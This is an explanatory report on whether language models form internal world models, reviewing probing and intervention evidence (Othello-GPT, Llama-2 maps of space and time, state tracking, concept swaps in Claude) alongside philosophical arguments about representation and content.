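# Do language models have world models? The interpretability evidence and the anti-representationalist critique

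## What is claimed when a language model is said to have a world model

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are neural networks that take in text and compute which text is likely to come next. Since the early 2020s, interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside these networks, have reported internal structures that correspond to things outside them, such as the squares of a game board, the positions of cities and the order of historical events. They often call these structures world models. Some also report that models represent goals. Many enactivists and ecological psychologists deny that such findings show representation, and some also deny that brains contain representations. Enactivists explain cognition by an organism's activity in its surroundings, while ecological psychologists explain it by the information and possibilities for action that an environment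 offers.

Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea of a world model to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. Early AI researchers built such models by hand. SHRDLU, a late-1960s program, could answer questions about blocks on a table, but nobody managed to extend the method to messier settings. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had dropped it, arguing that "the world is its own best model". Neural networks revived the idea because they seemed able to form models that no one had programmed.

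### How a language model works

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of "statistical relationship", which might break into "stat", "istical" and "relationship". During pre-training, the first stage of training, the network receives a passage from a very large collection of text and outputs a probability for each possible next token. A training program compares this output with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, so that the network would give the actual token a slightly higher probability. The program repeats this process an enormous number of times. To generate text, the trained model outputs its probabilities, a program picks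 a likely token and adds it to the passage, and the model runs again on the result.

The network has many layers between its input and output. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list. These numbers are the network's activations, and they vary with the input, unlike the weights, which are fixed after training. A list of *n* numbers can be treated as a point in *n*-dimensional space, so researchers speak of distances and directions in "activation space".

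Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, selected set of material, such as questions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights according to a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a separate network learns from their choices to score new responses, and that score is the reward. Developers also reward results that a program can check, such as the answer to a sum.

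These differences in training matter for the later question of what a model's internal states are about. As Williams notes, pre-training favours the likely continuation even when it is false. Human reviewers, however, may prefer an answer because it is true. Williams calls a model text-bound if its inputs, outputs and training consist of text (human feedback aside). Many current models also process images, so arguments that rely on models being text-bound apply to them only partly.

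### Probes and interventions

Suppose a small network reads short stories about a room with one lamp, and its activation at some layer is just two numbers. Two stories that end with the light on produce (3, 1) and (5, 3). Two that end with the light off produce (1, 3) and (3, 5). Neither number alone is enough to tell whether the light is on, since a 3 in either position occurs in both cases.

A probe is a small model that an experimenter trains to predict some property from activations. A linear probe can only multiply and add. Here it computes *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *b*, where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two activations, and outputs "on" if the result is above zero. Training starts with arbitrary values of *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* and adjusts them until the outputs match the experimenter's labels. The network's own weights don't change. With *w*₁ = 1, *w*₂ = −1 and *b* = 0, the four stories give 2,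 2, −2 and −2, so the probe gets all four right. The experimenter then tests it on new stories. If it still succeeds, the difference between the two activations carries information about the lamp. Experimenters keep probes simple because a complicated one might compute the lamp's state itself from whatever traces of the story remain, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

Even if a simple probe can read information from a network, the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Good enough equipment could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Similarly, suppose the lamp network's later layers only add the two numbers, so that (3, 1) and (1, 3) both give 4. Whether the light is on would then make no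 difference to the output, even though the probe gets it right every time.

To test whether the later layers use the difference between (3, 1) and (1, 3), the experimenter runs the network on a story in which the light is on, replaces (3, 1) with (1, 3) at the chosen layer, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the most likely continuation changes from "she read the letter" to "she felt for the switch", the output depends on the difference. If the later layers only add the two numbers, the output stays the same, because both pairs sum to 4. The new continuation also has to fit a story in which the light is off. Scrambling the activations would change the output too, but a nonsensical continuation would be little evidence that the network represents the state of the light.

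Some interventions, such as ablation and activation patching, need no probe. In ablation, the experimenter switches off a component and looks at what the network can no longer do. In activation patching, the experimenter stores the activations from one run and copies those of a single component into another run. In Millière and Buckner's example, the first run is on "The capital of France is" and the second is on "The capital of Germany is". If the output of the second run changes from "Berlin" to "Paris", the component helps produce the answer.

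A network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews is a real case similar to the lamp. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use it as their standard example in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* One neuron's activation tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network produced negative text when Radford's team held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. The neuron does not determine which character comes next, so it accounts for only one aspect of the output.

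### Vehicle, content and error

A printed city map shows Mill Street running through to the harbour, but the street really stops at a railway wall. The ink lines on the paper are the vehicle, the physical item that does the representing. Part of the map's content is that Mill Street reaches the harbour, and so the map misrepresents the city. The error is a mismatch between what the map shows and how the streets run, so no chemical analysis of the ink or paper would reveal it.

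A mistake of this sort need not cause trouble. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, imagines a map of Toronto that has the highways right and everything else wrong. A driver who keeps to the highways does as well with it as with a perfect map. Yetman also points out that a map carries information about how much ink was in stock at the factory that printed it, but doesn't represent the ink, because nobody uses that information to navigate. On Yetman's account, an internal state represents something if it carries information about it, the system can use that information to behave in ways that hold up under small changes of circumstance, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Millière and Buckner, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, add a condition that Yetman leaves out, which is that the state must be able to misrepresent. This report includes that condition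 and uses "representation" to mean an internal state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it.

In the lamp network, the candidate vehicle is the difference between the two activations, and the candidate content is that the light is on. Interpretability researchers often use the word "feature" for both. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, collects examples from well-known papers in which "feature" sometimes means a part of the network and sometimes means something the network detects, such as fur or a dog snout. An experiment can locate a candidate vehicle in the network without establishing its content, or what it is about.

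The meaning of "representation" varies from field to field. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), written by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguishes states that carry information, states that carry it in a form a later process could use, and states that a later process does use. A linear probe tests whether the information is in a usable form, and an intervention tests whether a later process uses it. Machine-learning researchers often use the word in the loosest sense, in which any activity in a network's hidden layers represents the input. In that sense, it is true but not very interesting that language models have representations, and no activity could count as misrepresenting the input.

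Suppose the difference between the lamp network's two numbers is also positive for stories set at noon with the curtains open. The network could be wrong about the lamp or right that the room is bright, and the numbers would be the same either way. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) discusses the general form of this difficulty, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. If a certain state is caused by dogs and by the occasional horse in bad light, it correlates best with "dog, or horse in bad light". If that is also what the state represents, it is never mistaken. Something besides correlation therefore has to determine the state's content. According to one family of theories, content depends on the function that the state acquired through evolution or learning. Enactivists doubt that any such theory succeeds, and they call the general difficulty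 the hard problem of content.

### Three uses of "world model"

*Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), an essay by World Labs, which builds software for generating three-dimensional environments, calls "world model" one of the most overloaded terms in AI. Three uses of the term matter for language models.

In the weakest sense, a world model is a record of the present state of some domain. Under Li and colleagues' formal definition, a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can turn the activations produced by a text into a simplified description of the situation the text reports. If a story describes the room with the lamp, a probe on the resulting activations must output "on" exactly when the lamp is on. In practice they accept a good approximation. They call the model causal if it can be used to predict some aspect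 of the network's output, as with the tone of the Amazon reviews. They set aside cases in which an equally simple function could get the same result from the raw input or the output, since the network would then have contributed little to that result. Their definition does not require the network to predict what would happen if someone unplugged the lamp.

In reinforcement learning, a world model is a simulator that takes a current state and an action and returns the next state, or probabilities for several next states. Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, explains how this differs from simpler kinds of model, using a scale proposed by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. A look-up table holds fixed answers to fixed questions. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets,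 shows that too. Predicting how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were heavier requires a simulation of gravity. Engineers sometimes use a language model as a simulator. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes a method called Reasoning via Planning, in which the same language model proposes actions and predicts, in words, the states they lead to. Useful predictions of this kind do not by themselves show what internal structure produces them.

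The term also covers components that designers build in. A game-playing program may contain the rules of the game because its programmers wrote them in, or it may have a separate module trained only to predict the next state. Either way, the designers know where the model is. The systems World Labs describes, which generate video or environments for training robots, are likewise built to be world models.

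The disputed claim is that a language model, though nobody designed it to, has formed an internal record of some domain's state, and that its output depends on that record. From here on, "world model" means such a record. The claim that the model also simulates the domain is stronger and needs its own tests.

### What the two sides disagree about

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a bold case for world models in remarks that Mitchell quotes. He describes text as "a projection of the world" and holds that a network trained to predict text acquires a usable representation of the world, including people's hopes and motivations. Critics reject different parts of this. Most could accept the result of swapping the lamp network's activations and still object to the sentence "the network represents that the light is on".

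The most sweeping objection is that language models have no representations at all, and people reach it in two ways. Some think of a model as a huge look-up table. Yetman finds this view in Dentella and colleagues (2024), and in one possible reading of Emily Bender and colleagues' 2021 description of language models as systems that stitch together sequences from their training data. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, so this view predicts that models will fail on unfamiliar inputs. Yetman argues that this prediction fails in several cases, including Othello-GPT, a network trained on transcripts of the board game Othello.

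Anti-representationalists about the mind take the other route, and they need not suppose that the network memorises anything. In *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, Facchin, who shares their view, lists the enactivists Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, the ecological psychologist Anthony Chemero, and Tim van Gelder, who treats cognition as a dynamical system. They argue that cognition is better explained without inner states that carry content, though Hutto and Myin make an exception for creatures that share a language and its practices. As far as Facchin knows, nobody in this camp denies that public signs represent. The words "the light is on" on a screen mean something to the people who read them, but these critics deny that the activations behind the words have any content of their own.

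A narrower objection is that models do have representations, but that these are about text. Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument for it in 2020, with a story that Williams retells. A very clever octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. Its replies are convincing, but it has never come across a coconut and cannot connect the signal for "coconut" to one. Their argument was about understanding language, but the same doubt arises for internal representation. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, defends a newer version. On this account, a model's activations after pre-training represent which words occur together, and fine-tuning redirects them towards what people believe, as expressed in their texts and ratings.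 The lamp network's two numbers would then be about which words occur with words like "lamp" and "bright".

Frances Egan, a philosopher who writes mainly about human minds and brains, has a different worry. Her *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) accepts that talk of representations picks out real causes of behaviour, but treats the content we assign to them as a gloss that serves our explanatory purposes. In a precis of the book, she adds that the same kind of state could have had another content, or none. On this view, the two numbers in the lamp network have the same effects whatever anyone calls them. The label "light on" helps a researcher see why the computation yields sensible stories, but it doesn't name a further cause. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, describe Egan's position as realism about vehicles combined with pragmatism about content, and call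 the two uneasy bedfellows.

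## The evidence from probing and intervention

The best-known evidence that a language model can form a world model comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs, black on one side and white on the other, on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the player then flips the trapped discs. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

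### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network, Othello-GPT, only to predict the next move in lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, and nothing in the data marked C4 as a neighbour of B4. They trained one version on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

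On new games, the version trained on random games made an illegal top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network of the same design. To check whether the network had simply memorised games, the researchers retrained it without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. The error rate was only 0.02%.

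They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. On the network trained on random games, the best linear probes had an error rate of 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which have a hidden layer, reduced the error to 1.7%. On the untrained network their error rate was still 25.4%, barely better than that of the linear probes, so they were probably not computing the board state by themselves.

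The researchers then edited the board that the probes had found. To change square E6 from white to black, for example, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read the square as black. Each step replaced the activations *x* with *x* − *α* ∂*L*/∂*x*, where *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board and *α* sets the step size. The weights and the list of moves stayed the same. Later layers also use activations from before the edit, so the researchers repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth to the last.

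If the network's output depends on this record, the moves it predicts should now be legal on a board with a black disc on E6. The researchers counted the legal moves on the edited board and took the same number of moves that the network rated most likely. They counted each illegal move in that set, and each legal move missing from it, as an error. The average over 1,000 positions was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On another 1,000 boards, which no sequence of legal moves can produce, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Memory of past games is a poor explanation for that result, since none of those boards could have occurred in training.

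Editing one square at a time also showed which squares a prediction depended on. In the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense if the network had learned some of the players' strategy.

### From black and white to mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network stored the board in a simple form, not the complicated one that the failure of the linear probes had suggested. The earlier probes had used the wrong labels, classifying discs as black or white. Othello-GPT predicts moves for black and white in turn, and the rules are the same for both, so the legality of a move depends on whether a disc belongs to the player about to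 move or to the opponent.

A little algebra shows why this defeated the linear probes. Let *v* be +1 if the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. The disc is black when *v* and *t* are equal and white when they differ. A linear probe that outputs "black" whenever *w*₁*v* + *w*₂*t* + *b* is above zero has to satisfy four conditions:

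- for the black cases, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* > 0 and −*w*₁ − *w*₂ + *b* > 0, which add up to *b* > 0;
- for the white cases, *w*₁ − *w*₂ + *b* < 0 and −*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* < 0, which add up to *b* < 0.

No choice of numbers does both. A probe could still learn which squares were empty. If it then guessed the colour of the other 47%, it would be wrong on about 23.5% of all squares, which is roughly the error rate at which the linear probes had stalled.

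With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes got up to 99.6% of squares right. Editing also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer, which cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors. They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting it changed the predictions as expected, but less cleanly, reducing the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

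Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, got almost the same probe results. Their edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game, and there is evidence that the network relies partly on shortcuts later in the game. They also trained single-layer networks, from which a linear probe could read about nine squares in ten, but editing the board representation did not change the next move as it should have. These small networks carried information about the board without using it, while a four-layer network did use its board representation.

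The work above used one small kind of network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven kinds of language model, including Llama-2, Mistral and GPT-2, on the same two collections of Othello games. When trained on all the random games, every model's top prediction was an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was 2.8% to 6.2%. Earlier training on ordinary language did not help much and often made the models perform worse.

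Yuan and Søgaard distrusted probes, which can pick up accidental correlations, so they compared the models with one another. They looked for a linear function that would turn one model's activations into another's for the same games, then measured how closely the results matched. The similarity scores ran from 69% to 97%. In the example positions they show, the square with the internal vector closest to that of the predicted move was next to it on the board. They consider this stronger evidence than the earlier papers had. It is broader, but they edited no activations, so it does not show that the models use the structure they have in common. The models in the comparison were also trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still predicted illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time.

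### What a result has to show

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who all worked on Othello-GPT, later set out their definition of a world model in symbols. *W* is the world, and the observation function *α* turns a state of the world into the network's input. The early layers, *f*₁, turn the input into activations *Z*. *M* is a simplified description of the world, *φ*₁ gives the correct description for each state, and *g* is a simple function from *Z* to *M*, such as a linear probe. The activations contain a world model if, for every state *w*,

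*φ*₁(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(*α*(*w*))).

In words, describing the world directly gives the same answer as observing it, running the network on the observation, and reading the activations. For the neuron that tracked the tone of Amazon reviews, *W* is the world of reviewers and their moods, and *α* is the process of writing and collecting reviews. *M* is the reviewer's mood, *φ*₁ is a human reader's judgement of it, and *g* just returns the value of one neuron.

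Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model *learned* if no equally simple function gets *M* from the raw input. Here *g* reads a single number, so the fair comparison is a function that reads a single character of the review. The neuron meets this test because one character reveals very little about the reviewer's mood. They call a world model *emergent* if no equally simple function gets *M* from the output. The neuron meets this test too, because the output is a prediction of the next character. If Radford's team had trained the network to sort reviews into good and bad, a neuron for mood would not have been surprising.

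Their condition for a *causal* world model is that *h*(*f*₂(*z*)) = *φ*₂(*g*(*z*)) for activations *z*, where *f*₂ is the rest of the network, *h* picks out the aspect, and *φ*₂ predicts that aspect from *M*. The neuron meets this condition for the tone of the text, but it is not causally complete, which would require *M* to determine the entire output. A world model is *local* if these conditions hold only for part of *W*. If the neuron tracked mood in reviews but not in court judgments, it would be local to reviews. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that local models are the most anyone will find in general-purpose systems.

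Othello-GPT does well by these standards, but only its representation of who owns each disc counts as learned. A square is occupied if its token appears anywhere in the list of moves, so a linear function of the input can compute occupancy. The representation of ownership is also emergent, since many different boards allow the same legal moves. The edits show that it is causal, but it is incomplete because of the shortcuts. The one-layer networks fail only the causality standard.

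### Places and dates in Llama-2

A network that sees only Othello moves has little else to learn, so the result might not carry over to models trained on ordinary text. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested pretrained models, using three sizes of Llama-2 and six of Pythia. They ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through each model, stored the activations at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City. For time, they trained probes to predict when historical figures died, when songs, films and books were released, and when newspaper headlines were published.

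They scored the probes by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. On names they had not seen, the probes of the largest Llama-2 model scored 0.911 for places worldwide, 0.864 for the United States and 0.359 for New York. Scores for dates ranged from 0.746 for headlines to 0.885 for songs, films and books. Scores were higher for larger models, and nonlinear probes did barely better than linear ones.

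Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the geography in such a map could come from the probe rather than the model. If the model stored only which country a place is in, the probe could learn each country's position from the labels and put every French town in the middle of France. To check, they left out whole countries when training the probes. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put nearer to its true location than it put the place itself. The share was 7% normally and 16% for places in a country the probe had never seen, while random guessing would give 50%. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself has the geometry, since it might store regions of other kinds.

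Gurnee and Tegmark intervened on single neurons. In the smallest Llama-2, they fixed the value of one neuron that tracked dates while the model completed sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19", and the predicted decade changed. When they switched off a neuron that tracked places, predictions worsened most in sentences such as one calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. Parts of the record therefore affect the output, but this is much weaker evidence than the Othello edits, because Gurnee and Tegmark did not move a city on the inferred map and check that the model's answers about distances or neighbouring towns changed to match.

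Li, Viégas and Wattenberg question whether the model learned the map that Gurnee and Tegmark found. Texts mention Lyon alongside Marseille more often than alongside Osaka. If someone counts how often each word appears near each place name, and reduces the table to the few dimensions along which it varies most, a linear function of those dimensions can give a rough map. The model may therefore have inherited its geography from word co-occurrence with little further computation. In Gurnee and Tegmark's favour, the earlier studies they cite covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Fitting the same probe to co-occurrence counts for the same 40,000 places would test this explanation. Without that test, the map is good evidence that the model's activations contain geographic information from text, but weaker evidence that the model did more than absorb co-occurrence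 statistics.

### Keeping track of things that change

Lyon doesn't move, so a model could store its position once. In a story where people move objects around, the situation keeps changing, as the board does in a game of Othello. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's example of a local world model comes from a 2021 study of this kind of text. The researchers fine-tuned language models on descriptions of actions in a small, fixed setting and could read the resulting situation from the activations with accuracy well above chance but far from perfect.

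Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied how a model arrives at the current state. They trained or fine-tuned language models to give the order of a set of objects after a series of reshuffles. The task has wider relevance because many other tracking problems can be translated into one about reshuffling five or more objects.

The natural method is to work out the order after each reshuffle in turn, which would take a network roughly one layer per reshuffle. It is quicker to combine neighbouring reshuffles first, which works because *a*₀*a*₁*a*₂*a*₃ = (*a*₀*a*₁)(*a*₂*a*₃). Eight reshuffles then become four pairs, two groups of four and one combined reshuffle, which takes three layers. With each extra layer, a probe should be able to read the order after one more reshuffle if the network works step by step, or after twice as many reshuffles if it groups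 them.

Probes and activation patching both gave evidence of grouping. Some networks first computed whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders. These networks could be less reliable on long sequences. None seemed to simulate the reshuffles one by one. The final order appears in the activations and affects the answer, but most of what comes before it is a summary of changes, with no running record of where each object is. The final order also isn't emergent in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense, because the researchers trained the networks to output it.

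Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found something similar in CodeLlama-13B, a model trained on text and code. Their prompts describe seven boxes, move objects in and out of them, and end with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". If the model kept a record of all the boxes, a probe at that last word should be able to locate any object. For the objects in the prompt, such probes were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. Probes that predicted only whether an object was in the box named at the end were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model apparently gathers the information about a box only once the prompt asks about it. When an object is removed from a box, the model suppresses that object's name for every box. Tang and colleagues correctly predicted new kinds of mistake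 from this shortcut.

This is a setback for the idea that language models carry a full picture of a described scene from sentence to sentence. The successful probes mostly read the answer that the model was about to give. They failed to find a record of all seven boxes, which would have been emergent. Tang and colleagues suspect that the model can do without such a record because the prompt names each object and the model can search it at the end. A model can't look up a disc's current colour in an Othello transcript, because no token gives it.

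*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) reconstructs the situation after every sentence of a story, and distinguishes decoders that use one sentence's activations from those that combine activations from several sentences. If only a decoder that combines them succeeds, the decoder, rather than the language model, may be tracking the situation.

### Swapping concepts in Claude

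The strongest evidence from large models so far comes from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Its July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, starts from the effects of activations instead of from labels. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations would alter the final layer at the current and later tokens, and averaged this over a thousand passages:

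*J* = E[∂*h*(final layer, token *t*′) / ∂*h*(this layer, token *t*)], with *t*′ at or after *t*.

Combining this with the step that turns final activations into token scores gives every token in the vocabulary a direction. Moving the activations along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average across contexts, to produce the word "spider" at some point.

The researchers then gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The "spider" direction was active in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the activations' components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and changed nothing else, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the appropriate new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

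The model seems to compute the animal first and the number of legs afterwards. Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by about 17% of the model's depth. If the "ant" direction simply contained a bit of "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

A record that a model uses should also serve more than one purpose. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the same way in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answers for China. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. These success rates are far below those of the near-perfect Othello edits, but this model is much larger and was not built for one small domain.

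The paper also gives a reason for caution about ordinary probes. The researchers built probes for the unstated middle step by averaging activations, then split each probe into a part made up of these word directions and a remainder. The word directions accounted for only about 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping that part alone changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers stopped the remainder from acting through the word directions. Most of what a probe picks up may therefore have little effect on the output.

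How far these are world models depends on the example. The prompt about France contains the word "France", so the model hardly had to infer which country was meant, and "spins webs" nearly identifies the spider. The sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 is a better case. The directions for 21, 42 and 49 ranked highest in successively later layers of Opus 4.5, and 42 appears in neither the prompt nor the answer and has to be calculated by multiplication. Activation patching confirmed that the model used the intermediate results at those depths. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition allows mathematical worlds, so this can count, though it records a calculation rather than a place or a scene.

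In one experiment, researchers edited a state in the model that was evidently not tied to the particular word the model output. Asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered with the Chinese for "big", while the English "big" was active in its middle layers. When the researchers replaced the English "big" with the English "long", the Chinese answer changed to "long". This is evidence against the simplest version of the objection that the method, because it finds directions through their effects on words, finds only words the model is about to output.

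The model can also use such a state for some tasks but not others. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The direction for "Spanish" was active in both tasks, but only the answer about authors depended on it.

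## The philosophical case that models represent the world and not only text

Claude's choice of a famous author depends on its internal direction for "Spanish". But something can affect an outcome without representing anything. The philosopher William Ramsey gives the example of a gun's firing pin, which reliably moves when someone pulls the trigger and sets off the cartridge. Calling the pin a representation of the trigger adds nothing to the explanation of how the gun works.

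In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), Ramsey turned this into the job description challenge. Anyone who says that a state of a system is a representation must explain what it does there that only a representation could do. Ramsey thinks a map meets this challenge because a driver can use it to work out a route before setting off, and the route is good because the lines on the map are arranged like the roads. A state doesn't meet it if it merely responds to something, as the firing pin does. Yetman quotes Ramsey's 2017 complaint that the representational theory of mind was "slowly becoming the 'causally relevant to the processing theory of mind'".

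Anyone who thinks that language models represent the world must therefore show that some of the models' internal states function as representations, and that these states represent cities, colours or game boards, not just the words people use about them.

### Three tests for a representation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Harding also proposes a way to test each of these three criteria with probes.

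Harding measures information as a reduction in uncertainty:

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*).

*H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about a property *Z* before seeing the activations *h*, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing them. Suppose *Z* is whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and both are equally common. Then *H*(*Z*) is one bit. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than *H*(*Z* | *h*), so if its expected loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the subject's number.

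It can still be hard to say which property a probe has found. Yetman discusses a study in which Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained probes on a Llama model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. The probes were right between 72% and 97% of the time, but they did much worse on negated versions of the statements, and some fell below chance. They had apparently detected something that correlated with truth in the original statements.

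To test whether a model uses the information its activations carry about a property, an experimenter removes that information, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If removing the information about number changes this to 50% each, the model was using it. If the probabilities become 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", the output may be worse, but the model still has the number right and the edit has damaged something else. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers use the activations, so Harding requires the edit to reduce the certainty of every successful probe for the property that could plausibly stand in for those layers. Probes for other properties should give nearly the same readings as before. In practice an experimenter can check only some of these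 probes, and when two properties are correlated closely enough, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent. This is a serious problem for deciding whether models represent the world or only text, because facts about the two are often closely correlated.

Harding's test for misrepresentation starts with an error made by the model. In a hypothetical case, BERT, an early language model, judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has treated "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher shifts the relevant activations towards "noun" and changes nothing else. If BERT then gives a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word. The Othello experiments instead replaced a correct record of the board with an incorrect one.

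Yetman objects that Harding ties each representation to a single task. A map of Toronto explains how someone gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also every other journey they could make with it. He also denies that misrepresentation explains failure, since a driver who always lines up the compass rose the wrong way round will get lost even with an accurate map. This is a good reason not to infer a false representation from a wrong answer. But a state must still be capable of error, or there would be nothing for it to get right.

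A firing pin might pass all three of Harding's tests. Its position carries information about the trigger, the gun's firing depends on that position, and if a worn pin slips forward by itself, pushing it back prevents a misfire. This suggests that answering Ramsey's challenge takes more than these criteria, though it doesn't refute them, since Harding offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation. The criteria also leave open whether a model represents the world or only text. Harding stipulates the task a model performs, and the examples are properties of language, such as grammatical number and part of speech.

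### What theories of content imply for language models

Philosophers disagree about what gives a state its content. Goldstein and Levinstein review the main theories in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* and argue that language models meet key conditions of each.

Informational theories of representation start from the idea that one thing can carry information about another, as smoke does about fire. Successful probes show that activations carry information about many things outside the model. Jerry Fodor also required representations to cause behaviour, and the Othello edits show that the model's record of the board does. He further required them to cause it in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. As evidence that networks meet this condition, Goldstein and Levinstein cite a 2024 study by Shai and colleagues, who trained networks only on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. The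 networks' activations came to encode the probability of each hidden state given the sequence so far, as well as information about outputs beyond the next one.

On structural theories, a state represents something only if relations among internal states mirror relations among the things represented. Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence includes tests that Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick ran on GPT-3 in 2022. The model received 60 examples that paired colour names with numerical codes, all from one part of the spectrum, and then had to name colours from another part. Yetman reports that the right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time. When the researchers rotated the colour space, so that every code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same, the figure was 36%. When they paired codes and names at random, it was 13%. The model can't have memorised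 the rotated pairs, so it must have captured something about how the colours are related. But the tests measured only outputs, so they don't show which internal states were responsible.

Function-based theories, which philosophers call teleosemantic, add that a state must have a function, which it gets from its history. Toads with a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects caught more flies, so evolution gave that state the function of responding to such objects. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training does something similar, because it keeps the weights that reduce prediction error. They see no reason why it should matter that mutations are random and training adjustments are not, since both processes set a standard for normal and abnormal performance. Hutto and Myin reply that a state can have the function of responding to something without having any content about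 it that could be true or false.

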